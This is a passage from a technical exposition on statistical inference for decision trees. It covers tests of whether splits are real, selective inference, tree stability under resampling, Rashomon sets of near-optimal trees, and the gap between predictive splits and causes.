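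The tree's overall accuracy on those cases is a much weaker check. Suppose the root attribute is real, with 80 per cent "yes" on one side and 20 per cent on the other, and below it the program splits on coin flips until the leaves are pure. Within each side of the root, the tree's predictions are then unrelated to the class. By the formula for trees grown on noise with unbalanced classes, the tree is wrong on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, of new cases. It gets about 68 of 100 held-out cases right, which is 3.6 standard errors better than guessing, although only one of its splits is real. The root alone gets 80 right, so comparing the full tree with its root would reveal the problem.

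Held-out cases run short quickly when each split is tested. If the analyst holds out half of 100 cases, only about twelve reach a node two levels below the root. With six cases in each branch, Fisher's exact test (the usual test for small tables) is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the branches' "yes" counts differ by at least five, such as six out of six against one out of six. A real difference of 70 per cent against 30 would rarely produce a gap that large.

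Ten-fold cross-validation wastes fewer cases than a single held-out test set, but it averages accuracy over ten trees that may have different splits, so it can't confirm a particular split in the tree grown on all the data. The ten training sets also overlap, which makes the uncertainty of that average hard to calculate. A permutation test that uses the cross-validated accuracy as its score avoids this calculation.

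*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) notes that an analyst who holds out part of the data can explore the rest in any way, including informal ways that nobody wrote down. The test on the held-out part stays valid as long as nobody looked at that part earlier. None of the more elaborate methods have this advantage.

### Corrections inside the learner

Some programs test each split as they grow the tree. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. For the coin-flip root above, this gives 10 × 0.0276, or 0.28, close to the permutation test's 0.24. A program that splits only when the corrected p-value is below 0.05 will split the root of the coin-flip data in 4.9 per cent of samples and leave a single leaf in the rest.

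The Bonferroni correction is too strict when attributes are correlated. For a nominal error rate of 10 per cent, it tests each of ten attributes at the 1 per cent level. If all ten attributes are copies of one another, a false split occurs 1 per cent of the time instead of 10, and a real attribute has to pass a stricter test than necessary. David Jensen and Paul Cohen compared remedies at this nominal rate in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (2000). Bonferroni adjustment worked for independent attributes but failed for correlated ones, while permutation tests and cross-validation kept to the intended rate in both cases.

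A correction that is right on average can still be overconfident in the samples where the search picked the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated several candidates, one with a true value of 4 and the others with 0, and observed each with a standard error of 1. They then put a Bonferroni-corrected 90 per cent interval around the highest observed value. The interval contained that candidate's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate came out highest.

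CHAID, which Gordon Kass published in 1980 as a successor to AID, applies Bonferroni's idea to attributes with many values. It merges values whose class proportions don't differ significantly, tests the merged attribute with a chi-square test, and multiplies the p-value by the number of ways the values could have been merged into that many groups. Ten values can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, so the uncorrected p-value must be below about 0.0001 to pass at the 5 per cent level. Many of these groupings are nearly the same, so this correction is also stricter than necessary.

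Torsten Hothorn, Kurt Hornik and Achim Zeileis introduced conditional inference trees, or CTree, in 2006. At each node, CTree tests each attribute against shuffled outcomes and selects the one with the lowest p-value before searching for a threshold. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes and stops splitting a node if no corrected p-value is below 0.05.

By default, CTree's test for two numeric variables is essentially a test of correlation. It can miss an attribute that is harmful at both high and low values, as blood pressure might be, because the attribute's correlation with the outcome can be near zero. The p-value also applies to the attribute as a whole, so it gives no information about the threshold printed beside it.

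GUIDE, a program by Wei-Yin Loh, uses p-values only to choose which attribute to split on. At each node, it fits a simple model, such as the average outcome, and records whether each case lies above or below the model's prediction. It then divides every numeric attribute into four bins at the quartiles and uses a chi-square test to see whether the bins differ in their proportions of high and low cases. GUIDE splits on the attribute with the lowest p-value, even if that p-value is high. After growing a large tree this way, it cuts the tree back with cost-complexity pruning.

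Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis (2019), in *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning*, compared these two programs with a third, MOB, which can fit a regression model in every node and splits where the model's coefficients seem to change. They showed that all three tests can be built from the same set of choices, including how to measure how badly the model fits each case, whether to keep only the sign of that measure, and whether to group each attribute's values into bins. In simulations, they varied these choices one at a time and measured how well each combination picked the correct attribute, first with the tests alone and then in trees with cost-complexity pruning.

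The measure of fit mattered most. GUIDE uses residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, while MOB uses scores, which measure how far, and in which direction, each case would move each coefficient of the model. Scores did much better in many scenarios, and keeping their full values did better than keeping only their signs.

A test on residuals can miss a real split. Suppose that a drug raises blood pressure with increasing dose in women and lowers it equally in men. A single line fitted to everybody is flat, and the residuals average zero in both sexes, so the test doesn't detect the difference between them. A test on the score for the slope can detect it, because that score multiplies each residual by the dose's distance from its average, and the product is positive on average for women and negative for men. In trees that predict a single average in each leaf, the score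 is just the residual, so the two tests use the same information. With a yes/no class, the residual's sign also carries the same information as the residual, so the three programs' tests would be nearly equivalent on the coin-flip data.

### The p-value of a split that won a search

An analyst who grows a tree with CART or C4.5 might then run an ordinary significance test on each split, using the same cases. Nakamura (2026), in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*, measured how often this produces false positives. The data had a yes/no class unrelated to ten numeric attributes, with 200 or 400 cases, and CART grew trees up to three questions deep with at least 20 cases in every branch. With 200 cases, CART chose among 1,610 possible cuts at the root. Between 35 and 99 per cent of the chosen splits were significant in ordinary tests at the 5 per cent level, depending on the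 setting and the level of the tree. With 400 cases and balanced classes, the figure at the root was 99.4 per cent.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same way. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, 90 per cent intervals for the average outcome in a region of a tree contained the true average only 36 per cent of the time when there was no signal. With a strong signal, they contained it 91 per cent of the time, because the program would have found nearly the same regions in almost any sample.

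The tables of the chi-square distribution describe an attribute chosen in advance. Selective inference replaces them with the distribution among samples in which the program would have chosen the same split. In the coin-flip example, suppose that the runner-up at the root gained 0.016 bits, a chi-square value of 2.22. The winner must have scored more than 2.22, or it would not be at the root. The fair comparison is therefore with chance values above 2.22, and the corrected p-value is

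$$\frac{P(\chi^2_1\ge 4.85)}{P(\chi^2_1\ge 2.22)}=\frac{0.0276}{0.136}=0.20 .$$

If the root attribute had instead split the sample into groups with 70 and 30 per cent "yes", its chi-square value would be about 16.5 and its corrected p-value 0.0004. The correction does little to weaken the evidence for a real attribute that splits the data much better than the others.

Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, worked this out for CART trees that predict a numeric outcome. To test a split into groups $A$ and $B$, they condition on $A$ and $B$ being the two branches of one split in the pruned tree. They also hold fixed everything in the data except the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, which they call $\phi$. Raising the outcomes in one group and lowering them in the other changes $\phi$ without changing the combined average. The set $S$ contains every value of $\phi$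 for which CART would still produce this split.

In one of their examples with 100 cases, the observed difference was −14.9 and $S$ consisted of the values from −19.8 to −1.8 and from 0.9 to 34.9. Zero is not in $S$, because CART would not have made this split if the two averages had been equal. The p-value, or tree-value, is

$$p=P\big(|\phi|\ge|\phi_{\text{obs}}|\ \big|\ \phi\in S\big),$$

where $\phi$ has a normal distribution with mean zero. The program doesn't have to grow thousands of trees to find $S$, since each comparison that CART made on the way to the split becomes a quadratic inequality in $\phi$.

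On 5,000 data sets of pure noise, the tree-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, so 5 per cent of them fell below 0.05. A second simulation generated data sets of 200 cases and ten attributes from a three-level tree, at many signal strengths, and measured how often 95 per cent intervals for the difference between two branches contained the true difference.

| Level of the split | Ordinary intervals (%) | Selective intervals (%) | Half the data held out (%) |
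|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

The held-out intervals miss the true averages too often only because this comparison uses the averages for all 200 cases, including the half used to grow the tree. They are accurate for the held-out cases alone. Selective tests had more power than tests on held-out data because CART found more of the true splits when it could use every case.

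The method assumes normally distributed outcomes with a known variance. If the variance has to be estimated, the intervals become slightly too narrow or the tests become weaker, depending on the estimate used. When the chosen split was only slightly better than the alternatives, the data contain little information about it, and the intervals can be too wide to be useful. This happens most often deep in the tree.

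In 2019, Loh and colleagues proposed a different repair, which is to resample the data, grow a tree on each resample, and widen the ordinary intervals until they contain the original sample's averages often enough. When Neufeld and colleagues adapted this method to CART and tried it on pure noise, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 54 to 75 per cent of the time. The resamples share many cases with the original data, so a chance pattern in the original tends to reappear in them and looks real.

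Data from the Box Lunch Study, a trial of how portion sizes affect calorie intake, show how much the choice of test matters. Both CART and CTree first divided the participants at a hunger score of 1.8. CTree gave this split a p-value below 0.001, but the split's tree-value was 0.44. The two results are compatible because calorie intake rises with hunger, but the data contain little evidence that people just above and below 1.8 form two groups with different average intakes. An analyst can therefore use CTree's result to name hunger as relevant, but not to justify sorting patients into "hungry" and "not hungry" at 1.8.

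### Newer methods

Tree-values don't apply to a yes/no class such as the one in the coin-flip data. Nakamura handles such classes with a restricted form of shuffling. If everybody at a node has the same risk, all arrangements of the "yes" and "no" labels at that node are equally probable. Fisher's exact test counts all of these arrangements, while Nakamura's test counts only those that would have led CART to choose the same question at this node and at every node above it.

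There are usually too many arrangements to list, so the program samples them. In each attempt, it picks one "yes" case and one "no" case, swaps their labels, and keeps the swap if CART would still have taken the same path. After 100 attempts, it starts 199 separate walks from the resulting arrangement, each 100 attempts long. If the hypothesis is true, the real data are statistically interchangeable with the 199 endpoints, even if the walks never reach some of the allowed arrangements.

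On pure noise, this test wrongly judged between 4.2 and 5.8 per cent of splits to be real when it broke ties at random, and no more than 2.8 per cent when it treated ties cautiously. Its power to detect real splits was modest. The figures below are for a split at the third level of a tree fitted to 400 cases, with about 100 of them in the group being divided.

| True difference in risk | Power, independent attributes (%) | Power, correlated attributes (%) |
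|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 32.2 | 24.1 |
| 0.4 | 70.8 | 51.0 |

These figures count only the samples in which CART reached the relevant part of the data. With a difference of 0.4 and independent attributes, CART got there in 29 per cent of samples, so the whole procedure found and confirmed the difference in only 21 per cent. Running the walks five times as long hardly helped.

In *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024) add a random number to the gain of every candidate split before choosing the largest, so a split that narrowly won might have lost. Each value of $\phi$ then gets a weight equal to the probability that the randomised program would have made the same splits, instead of falling strictly inside or outside $S$. This removes the sharp boundaries that make tree-value intervals so wide.

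They tried the method on 500 people waiting for mental health care, predicting a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. When they grew the tree on 300 patients, the intervals for the leaves averaged 9.3 points long, compared with 20.5 for tree-values and 12.0 for a method that divides the information in each outcome between growing and testing. With 225 patients, the tree-value intervals averaged 80.5 points, about three times the length of the scale. The randomised tree predicted new patients' scores slightly better than the others, so the added noise did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

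Bakshi and Panigrahi (2025), in *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism*, extend the idea to yes/no classes. Their program chooses split $s$ with probability

$$P(s)=\frac{e^{G(s)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{s'}e^{G(s')/\varepsilon}},$$

where $G(s)$ is the gain and $\varepsilon$ controls the randomness. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a coin-flip attribute that gains 0.027 bits is three times as likely to be chosen as one that gains 0.016. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the program becomes an ordinary greedy learner. Its guarantees hold for large samples and do not depend on which measure of gain the program uses.

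Random choices make a tree harder to use as an explanation, because two runs on the same data can produce different trees. An analyst can also rerun the program until a pleasing tree appears, which adds another round of selection that the calculation doesn't account for.

Most of these guarantees apply to one split at a time. *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026) provides a test for splits that separate trial patients who respond differently to a treatment. The analyst must name a position in the tree beforehand, and if pruning has removed the split there, the method returns no result. Testing every split brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. If six of a tree's seven splits are due to chance and the tests are independent, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the six will pass at the 5 per cent level.

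### How far a passed test should change a belief

A sensible-looking tree was weak evidence because noise produces one almost as often as real structure does. A good test differs in just this respect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 per cent of real splits pass it and 5 per cent of chance splits do. Someone who thought a split as likely to be real as not should then believe in it with probability

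$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.05}=0.94 .$$

The starting point still matters. If only one candidate in ten is real, a pass raises the probability from 10 to 64 per cent.

A test's power matters as much as its error rate. If a split has an even chance of being real, passing a test with the 71 per cent power that Nakamura found for a large difference raises that chance to 93 per cent. With 10 per cent power, for a difference of 0.2, a pass raises it only to 67 per cent, and a failure lowers it only to 49 per cent. Failing a weak test is therefore poor evidence that a split is noise. When a split was chosen by a search, the ordinary test passes nearly every real split but also up to 99 per cent of chance ones, so a pass can leave the probability at about 50 per cent.

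### Attributes that matter only together

The main objection to strict tests is that they can stop a tree before it reaches a real pattern. For example, a class might be "yes" exactly when the first two coin flips agree (the negation of exclusive-or). Neither flip is informative alone, so CTree will stop at the root in about 95 per cent of samples, even though splitting on one flip and then the other would classify every case correctly.

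The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. In the simulations for *Tree-Values*, the attribute that defined the second level of the true tree sometimes had little effect on its own but a large effect in combination with a third attribute. CTree tended to stop after one level. CART kept splitting and found more of the true splits, and the selective test then confirmed more of them.

The usual reply is to grow the tree first and prune it later, as CART does. Pruning evaluates a subtree as a whole, so a useless first split can survive because of a useful one beneath it. This preserves the tree's accuracy but doesn't make its top easier to interpret. In the exclusive-or example, all ten attributes look equally useless at the root, so a greedy learner starts with one of the two relevant ones in only about a fifth of samples. In the rest, it splits on an irrelevant attribute at the root and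 finds the real pattern further down, and pruning can't remove the root without losing that pattern.

Testing pairs of attributes is a more direct remedy, and Loh designed GUIDE to do so. Ten attributes form only 45 pairs, and the pair in the example gains a full bit, far more than it would need to remain significant after any correction for 45 comparisons. But 1,000 attributes form 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, so searching for larger combinations soon becomes slow and requires a severe correction.

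Defenders of strict tests can also answer that exclusive-or hides the attributes' individual effects only when heads and tails are exactly balanced. If the second attribute comes up heads 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the first attribute has an effect of its own, and the class is "yes" for 60 per cent of cases where the first attribute is heads and 40 per cent where it is tails. A Bonferroni-corrected test of ten attributes would detect this effect in about 21 per cent of samples with 100 cases and 88 per cent with 400. Once the first attribute is at the root, the second is easy to find. How often real data come close to perfect balance is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field. Balance is more likely in a designed experiment, where the researcher assigns half the cases to each condition.

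The same objection applies to selective tests, because they also compare the averages of two branches. Nakamura generated data in which each person's risk was either 10 or 90 per cent, depending on the signs of four attributes together. No tree with three levels can separate those groups, and the test found about 5 per cent of splits significant at every level, the same as on pure noise. The branches did have equal average risks, but a reader who concluded that the attributes had nothing to do with the outcome would have been wrong.

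A permutation test of the whole procedure can detect an exclusive-or pattern if the test's score depends on the complete tree. Cross-validated accuracy can distinguish the pattern from noise, provided that the program grows trees deep enough to use both attributes. The root's gain measures only the first split, where exclusive-or data look like noise.

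## Whether the same tree would come back on new data

A permutation test can show that a data set contains some structure without showing that the printed tree has the right shape. Liu and White (1994), in *The Importance of Attribute Selection Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, generated data with a strong signal but no preferred tree. The data had 100 cases, 50 in each class, and eleven numeric attributes. They drew every value from the same normal distribution and added one standard deviation for cases in the second class, so all eleven attributes were equally informative. Trees grown with information gain classified 77.8 per cent of cases correctly in cross-validation. That is more than five standard errors better than guessing for 100 cases, so such data would pass almost any test for signal.

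But the eleven attributes are interchangeable, so the argument about renaming columns applies to them too, and each has a one-in-eleven chance of being the root. A tree fitted to a second sample would usually have a different root. The root is about as unpredictable as in a tree fitted to coin flips, even though every attribute that might appear there is truly related to the class.

### Measuring how much a tree changes

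Structural stability is the degree to which a tree's attributes, thresholds and order of splits stay the same when the data change. The most direct way to measure it is to collect many new samples and grow a tree on each. The analyst then records how often each attribute is the root, how much the thresholds vary, and which pairs of attributes appear on the same path.

Counting the pairs is useful because two trees can contain the same questions in a different order. Suppose a patient is high-risk only if two conditions both hold. A tree can test either condition first and make the same predictions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). They point out that the two conditions still get different scores on the usual importance measure, depending on which comes first.

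In the coin-flip example, each attribute should be the root of about a tenth of the trees grown on fresh data sets. Any given pair of attributes should appear as the root and one of its children in about 4 per cent of these trees.

Most analysts have only one sample, so they make new ones from it. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Each resample contains about 63 of the original cases, some of them more than once. Because the resamples share so many cases with the original sample, a split that was chosen by chance can appear again and look stable.

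The chi-square values of the coin flips show how large the effect is. The winner, the coin flip chosen for the root, has an average value of 3.8. The average over all ten is 1, so the other nine average about 0.7. Resampling keeps these accidental differences and adds new random variation, which raises each expected value by about 1. In a resample, the winner therefore has an expected value of 4.8, against 1.7 for each of the others. By a normal approximation, it returns to the root in about a third of resamples, but it would return in only a tenth of fresh data sets. In the luckiest tenth of data sets, it returns in about half of the resamples or more.

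An analyst who sees "smoker" at the root of 40 per cent of resampled trees should therefore compare that figure with results from shuffled data, rather than with 10 per cent. This means shuffling the class labels and repeating the whole resampling exercise, many times over. Alternatively, the analyst can split the cases randomly in half and grow a tree on each half. The halves have no cases in common, so if the class labels are coin flips, the two roots agree only one time in ten. But each tree has half as much data, so it will be less stable than a tree grown on all of it.

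### How stable real trees are

One database in Geurts and Wehenkel's *Investigation and Reduction of Discretization Variance in Decision Tree Induction* (2000) held 20,000 cases about the stability of an electric power system, with six attributes that completely determine the class. They drew 50 random samples of 500 cases from a pool of 16,000 and grew a tree on each. All 50 trees had the same attribute at the root. One level down, only 27 agreed on the left-hand attribute and 22 on the right-hand one. If those two choices were independent, only about one tree in four would have the most common attribute in both places. So even when the attributes completely determine the class, 500 cases may be enough to settle which attribute goes at the root but not which ones go below it.

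Thresholds varied too. For one numeric attribute of the power data, Geurts and Wehenkel drew 100 samples of each size and recorded where the best-scoring cut fell. The table gives the standard deviation of the cut for the usual method and two alternatives. The standard deviation of the attribute itself was 170.

| Cases per sample | Best-scoring cut | Midpoint of the good cuts | Median of the attribute |
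|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.0 | 34.6 | 38.2 |
| 500 | 55.4 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| 2,000 | 36.8 | 14.3 | 6.1 |

With forty times as many cases, the spread of the median fell by a factor of 6.3, the square root of 40, as expected, but the spread of the best-scoring cut fell by a factor of only 2.5. The score is nearly flat and very jagged around its peak, so changing a few cases can move the maximum a long way. The method in the middle column uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest cuts whose scores are close to the best. This steadies the threshold but adds some bias in small samples. The lowest and highest of those cuts would be more informative to someone reading the tree than either method's single number.

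Geurts and Wehenkel also kept one tree's questions fixed and used new samples only to recalculate the class proportions in its leaves. The variance of the predictions was then 0.004, compared with 0.05 when the questions could also change, so nearly all of the variance came from the choice of questions.

Taddy, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Forests*, cite this work as showing that the location and order of splits is often no better than random. That is too strong, given that all 50 trees had the same root. They themselves argue that the top of a tree is stable in large samples. They fitted a tree to data on house prices in 20,640 Californian census blocks, requiring at least 3,500 blocks in each leaf, and got a tree with five leaves. Then they regrew the tree 100 times, giving every block a new random weight each time. The same tree came back 62 times. In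 another 28, the only difference was that the third split used income instead of the age of the housing. The first two splits were on median income every time, at nearly the same thresholds.

Their explanation starts from the margin between the winning attribute and a rival. Let $z$ be that margin divided by its standard deviation from case to case. With $n$ cases at the node, the probability that reweighting puts the rival ahead is about

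$$\Phi\left(-z\sqrt n\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $z$ stays the same as the sample grows, this probability shrinks exponentially. Taddy and colleagues simplify the result to say that, with $p$ possible splits, the original split returns with a probability of at least roughly

$$1-\frac{p}{\sqrt n}\,e^{-n}.$$

The simplified formula is misleading for noise. For ten coin flips and 100 cases, it makes the root practically certain, when the true probability is about a third. The error comes from treating $z$ as fixed. On coin flips, the margin shrinks as the sample grows, so $z\sqrt n$ stays about the same size, and a million cases determine the root no more reliably than a hundred. The result therefore applies to attributes whose real effects differ in strength, as those of income and the attributes competing with it presumably do in California. It would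 not apply to Liu and White's eleven equal attributes.

Even when each split is stable, the whole tree may not be. If every split has a 90 per cent chance of reappearing on new data, given that the ones above it did, a tree with seven splits reappears intact 48 per cent of the time and a tree with 31 splits 4 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the stability of the lower levels, where each split is less likely to reappear because it is based on fewer cases. A different split near the top also changes which cases reach every node below it.

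### A dispute about choosing attributes at random

A tree's accuracy is a weak defence of its questions, though analysts often point to it. This became clear in a dispute that began with *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989), which compared ten ways of scoring attributes with picking an attribute at random at every node. The four data sets, of 150 to 300 cases each, covered business students' degrees, breast cancer, irises and the digits of a faulty calculator display. Mingers randomly split each one into training and test cases nine times.

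Choosing attributes at random roughly doubled the size of the trees before pruning. After pruning, random choice had an average error of 27.5 per cent on the cancer data, against 23.8 for the ten scores, and 37.7 against 34.3 on the digits. It did slightly better on the students' degrees, with 36.7 against 37.6. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mingers concluded that random choice gives trees that are just as accurate.

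Wray Buntine and Tim Niblett disputed this in 1992. Liu and White report that Buntine and Niblett ran more careful experiments, which included three of Mingers's four data sets, and found that random choice reduced accuracy. Buntine and Niblett's main objection was that Mingers had used the test cases to select the best pruned tree, which his paper acknowledges. Liu and White add that random choice had the highest error of any method on three of the four data sets, and that Mingers's statistical analysis was probably too insensitive to detect the difference.

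Liu and White then tried to explain when random choice does harm. They generated data sets of 100 cases with one informative attribute and between 1 and 80 useless ones.

| Useless attributes | Accuracy with information gain (%) | Accuracy with random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| 5 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| 20 | 76.8 | 57.0 |
| 80 | 75.6 | 52.7 |

Information gain put the informative attribute at the root every time. Choosing attributes at random often left it out or put useless attributes above it. Pruning couldn't remove the useless attributes above it, because pruning worked upwards from the leaves and stopped at the first significant split.

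With the eleven equally informative attributes, however, random choice scored 76.6 per cent, only 1.2 points below information gain. When Liu and White made ten attributes informative to different degrees, the gap was 4.3 points. So Mingers's claim is false in general but nearly true when the attributes can substitute for one another. A tree's accuracy is then almost no evidence for its particular questions, because choosing the questions at random gives nearly the same accuracy.

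### How many trees fit the same data

In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) counted the different trees that fit the same data. Each case had five yes/no attributes and belonged to the class if X, Y and Z all held, or if A and B both held. They picked 20 of the 32 possible combinations at random as training cases, used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and tested those trees on the other 12. They repeated this 100 times.

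The smallest correct tree for this class has eight questions. On average, 377 trees of that size classified every training case correctly, and about 18 of them were also right on the other twelve combinations. With thirteen questions, 5,069 trees classified every training case correctly, and 67 of them were also right on the other twelve. The data contained no errors and no useless attributes.

Choosing the simplest tree doesn't solve the problem. In 999 out of 1,000 further trials, at least one tree with fewer than eight questions fitted the training cases, although a correct tree needs at least eight. When the smallest fitting tree had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56 per cent of the time and equally accurate 21 per cent of the time. Still, the smaller of two fitting trees usually predicted better, and Murphy and Pazzani recommend preferring simple trees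 when nothing is known about the subject. Their advice is about prediction and gives little reason to believe that the simplest tree's questions are the right ones.

Real data seldom allow a perfect fit, so more recent work looks at trees that come close to the best. Score a tree $T$ by

$$\mathrm{Obj}(T)=\text{errors}(T)+\gamma\times\text{leaves}(T),$$

where $\gamma$ is a penalty for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

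McTavish and colleagues listed the Rashomon sets of four real data sets. The table gives the average number of trees in each Rashomon set and the number left when predictively equivalent trees are counted once.

| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Without equivalent trees |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years of release from prison (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Quality of wines | 6,936 | 1,409 |
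| Malignant or benign breast tumours | 24,052 | 4,657 |
| Acceptance of shopping coupons | 666 | 55 |

Between five and twelve trees in each set share the same logic, so much of the variety is only in the order of the questions. An equivalent tree may have a different attribute at the root, which matters to anyone who reads the root as the most important cause. After these duplicates are removed, the trees for the COMPAS data still make 2,135 different sets of predictions, with nearly the same score.

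Randomness in the outcome probably adds to the number. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, study what happens when each class label is flipped with probability $\rho$. A group in which a proportion $q$ of cases is "yes" then has the proportion

$$q(1-2\rho)+\rho .$$

Suppose one attribute divides the cases into groups with 80 and 20 per cent "yes", and another into groups with 70 and 30. The gap between groups is 20 points wider for the first attribute than for the second. If a quarter of the labels flip, the groups have 65 and 35 per cent for the first attribute and 60 and 40 for the second, so the first attribute's gap is only 10 points wider. Boner and colleagues prove that, for trees without a leaf penalty, more attributes come close to the best one as noise increases, and more trees contain at least one of these good attributes.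 Most near-optimal trees contain one, so the researchers infer that the Rashomon set might also grow, but they don't prove it.

With a leaf penalty, label noise also simplifies the best tree. Boner and colleagues show that when a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is flipped, the best tree is, on average, the one that clean labels would give with the penalty multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho)$. Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

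### Listing the rivals

Finding all these trees takes a lot of computation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4\times10^{18}$ possible trees with at most four questions on a path and only 20 yes/no attributes. The paper's program, PRAXIS, quickly estimates how good a tree each split could lead to and discards splits that look unpromising. It recovers almost the whole set in much less time than exact methods. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an exact method that lists the trees in order of score, so a user can stop after the best thousand.

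Both programs need yes/no attributes, so analysts usually reduce each numeric attribute to a few thresholds first. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program that finds the complete set using every possible threshold. On census data with 27,237 candidate thresholds, the exact version took about 39 hours and an approximate version about five minutes. The paper's experiments show that a coarse choice of thresholds can miss many trees and sometimes important attributes.

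According to the PRAXIS paper, earlier studies found that growing a tree on each of many bootstrap samples misses many members of the Rashomon set, whether the program is greedy or finds the best tree for each sample. A tree can therefore come back in every resample even though thousands of other trees fit the original data about as well. An analyst who has the whole Rashomon set can check whether a claim such as "income matters" holds for every tree in it. But the analyst can't tell from the set whether the data contain any signal, because a data set of coin flips has near-optimal trees too.

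### When a greedy learner draws the wrong shape

A question can also reappear reliably in trees fitted to new data and still be unnecessary. In *On classification trees and random forests in corpus linguistics*, Gries (2020) constructed 20 cases with three yes/no attributes. Used alone, the first attribute predicts the class correctly 70 per cent of the time, the second 60 per cent and the third 50 per cent. The second and third together predict it perfectly, so the first is not needed.

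Gries ran several standard tree programs on these data. One program split on the first attribute and then the third, and classified 75 per cent of the cases correctly. RPART split only on the first attribute and classified 70 per cent correctly, and CTree made no split at all. Gries then copied the data ten times to make 200 cases. All the programs reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they still put the unnecessary attribute at the root. Pruning the trees from the first two programs reduced their accuracy to 85 per cent and left that attribute in place.

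Unlike the attributes in the exclusive-or problem, the first attribute here is clearly associated with the class. With 200 cases its chi-square value is 32, so it would pass any of the usual tests and would return to the root in most resamples. We can see that it is superfluous only by comparing the tree with a different kind of tree. When Gries added each pair of attributes as a single combined attribute, every program selected the combination of the second and third, which was sufficient on its own. Gries invented the data to illustrate the problem and doesn't suggest that real language data usually look like this.

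Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*, prove that the distortion can be enormous. Their construction builds on a function that looks up the contents of a numbered box. For example, eight yes/no attributes can be the contents of eight boxes, and three more can form a binary number that selects one box. The class is the content of that box. A tree that starts with the three number attributes needs only four questions to classify any case.

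If all the attributes are fair coin flips, no number attribute is related to the class by itself. The contents of each box are slightly related to it, because each box is the chosen one an eighth of the time. The class is "yes" in 56 per cent of cases where a given box contains "yes" and in 44 per cent of those where it contains "no". A greedy learner therefore tests the contents of a box first, although they should be tested last.

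In less evenly balanced data, the number attributes may show an effect of their own, and the learner might recover. Blanc and colleagues prevent this by replacing each number attribute with a group of attributes, where all that matters is whether the count of "yes" values is odd or even. With $k$ such groups, the number of questions per path in a correct tree grows in proportion to $k$, but a greedy learner must grow a tree at least $2^k$ questions deep (1,024 for $k=10$) to avoid a substantial error.

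The proof covers a broad class of splitting criteria, including CART's Gini index, and allows unbalanced attributes. The fact that real data are rarely in perfect balance therefore does not always make exclusive-or patterns harmless. Alon Brutzkus and colleagues had shown in 2020 that slight random imbalances let greedy learners succeed when the class depends on only $k$ attributes. But a tree with $k$ questions on each path can involve nearly $2^k$ different attributes, and the guarantee fails for some of these larger trees.

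Blanc and colleagues designed their functions to make greedy learners fail, and the proof does not show how often real data resemble them. Where they do, collecting more cases would not correct the order of the questions. The proof is for unlimited data, and the contents of the boxes have the highest gain in the population as well as in the sample.

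## Why a real split still need not name a cause

More data also can't settle whether a split describes a cause. Suppose an attribute sits at the root of a tree, passes a permutation test and comes back in every new sample. The class really is more common on one side of the split than on the other, so knowing the attribute helps to predict the class. For a split lower down, the same is true among the cases that reach that node. But a doctor usually wants to know whether changing the attribute would change the class. The split compares

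$$P(Y=1\mid X=1)\quad\text{with}\quad P(Y=1\mid X=0),$$

while the doctor's decision depends on

$$P\big(Y=1\mid do(X=1)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(Y=1\mid do(X=0)\big),$$

where $do(X=1)$ means that somebody sets the attribute to 1, whatever it would otherwise have been. One comparison can show a large difference when the other shows none.

### A blood test at the root

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an undiagnosed illness. Within a year, 70 per cent of the ill patients and 30 per cent of the others return to hospital. The illness also raises the level of a protein in the blood and makes people tired, but neither the protein nor the tiredness affects whether a patient returns.

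The records contain the result of a blood test for the protein and the answer to a question about tiredness. The blood result is high for 90 per cent of ill patients and normal for 90 per cent of the others. For the tiredness question, both figures are 75 per cent, and its errors are unrelated to those of the blood test. Of the patients with high protein, 90 per cent are ill, so their readmission rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent.

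| Attribute | Readmission if yes (%) | Readmission if no (%) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High protein | 66 | 34 | 0.075 |
| Tired | 60 | 40 | 0.029 |

With 1,000 patients, the protein will be at the root in more than 99 per cent of samples, with a chi-square value of about 104. This split would pass any reasonable test for chance.

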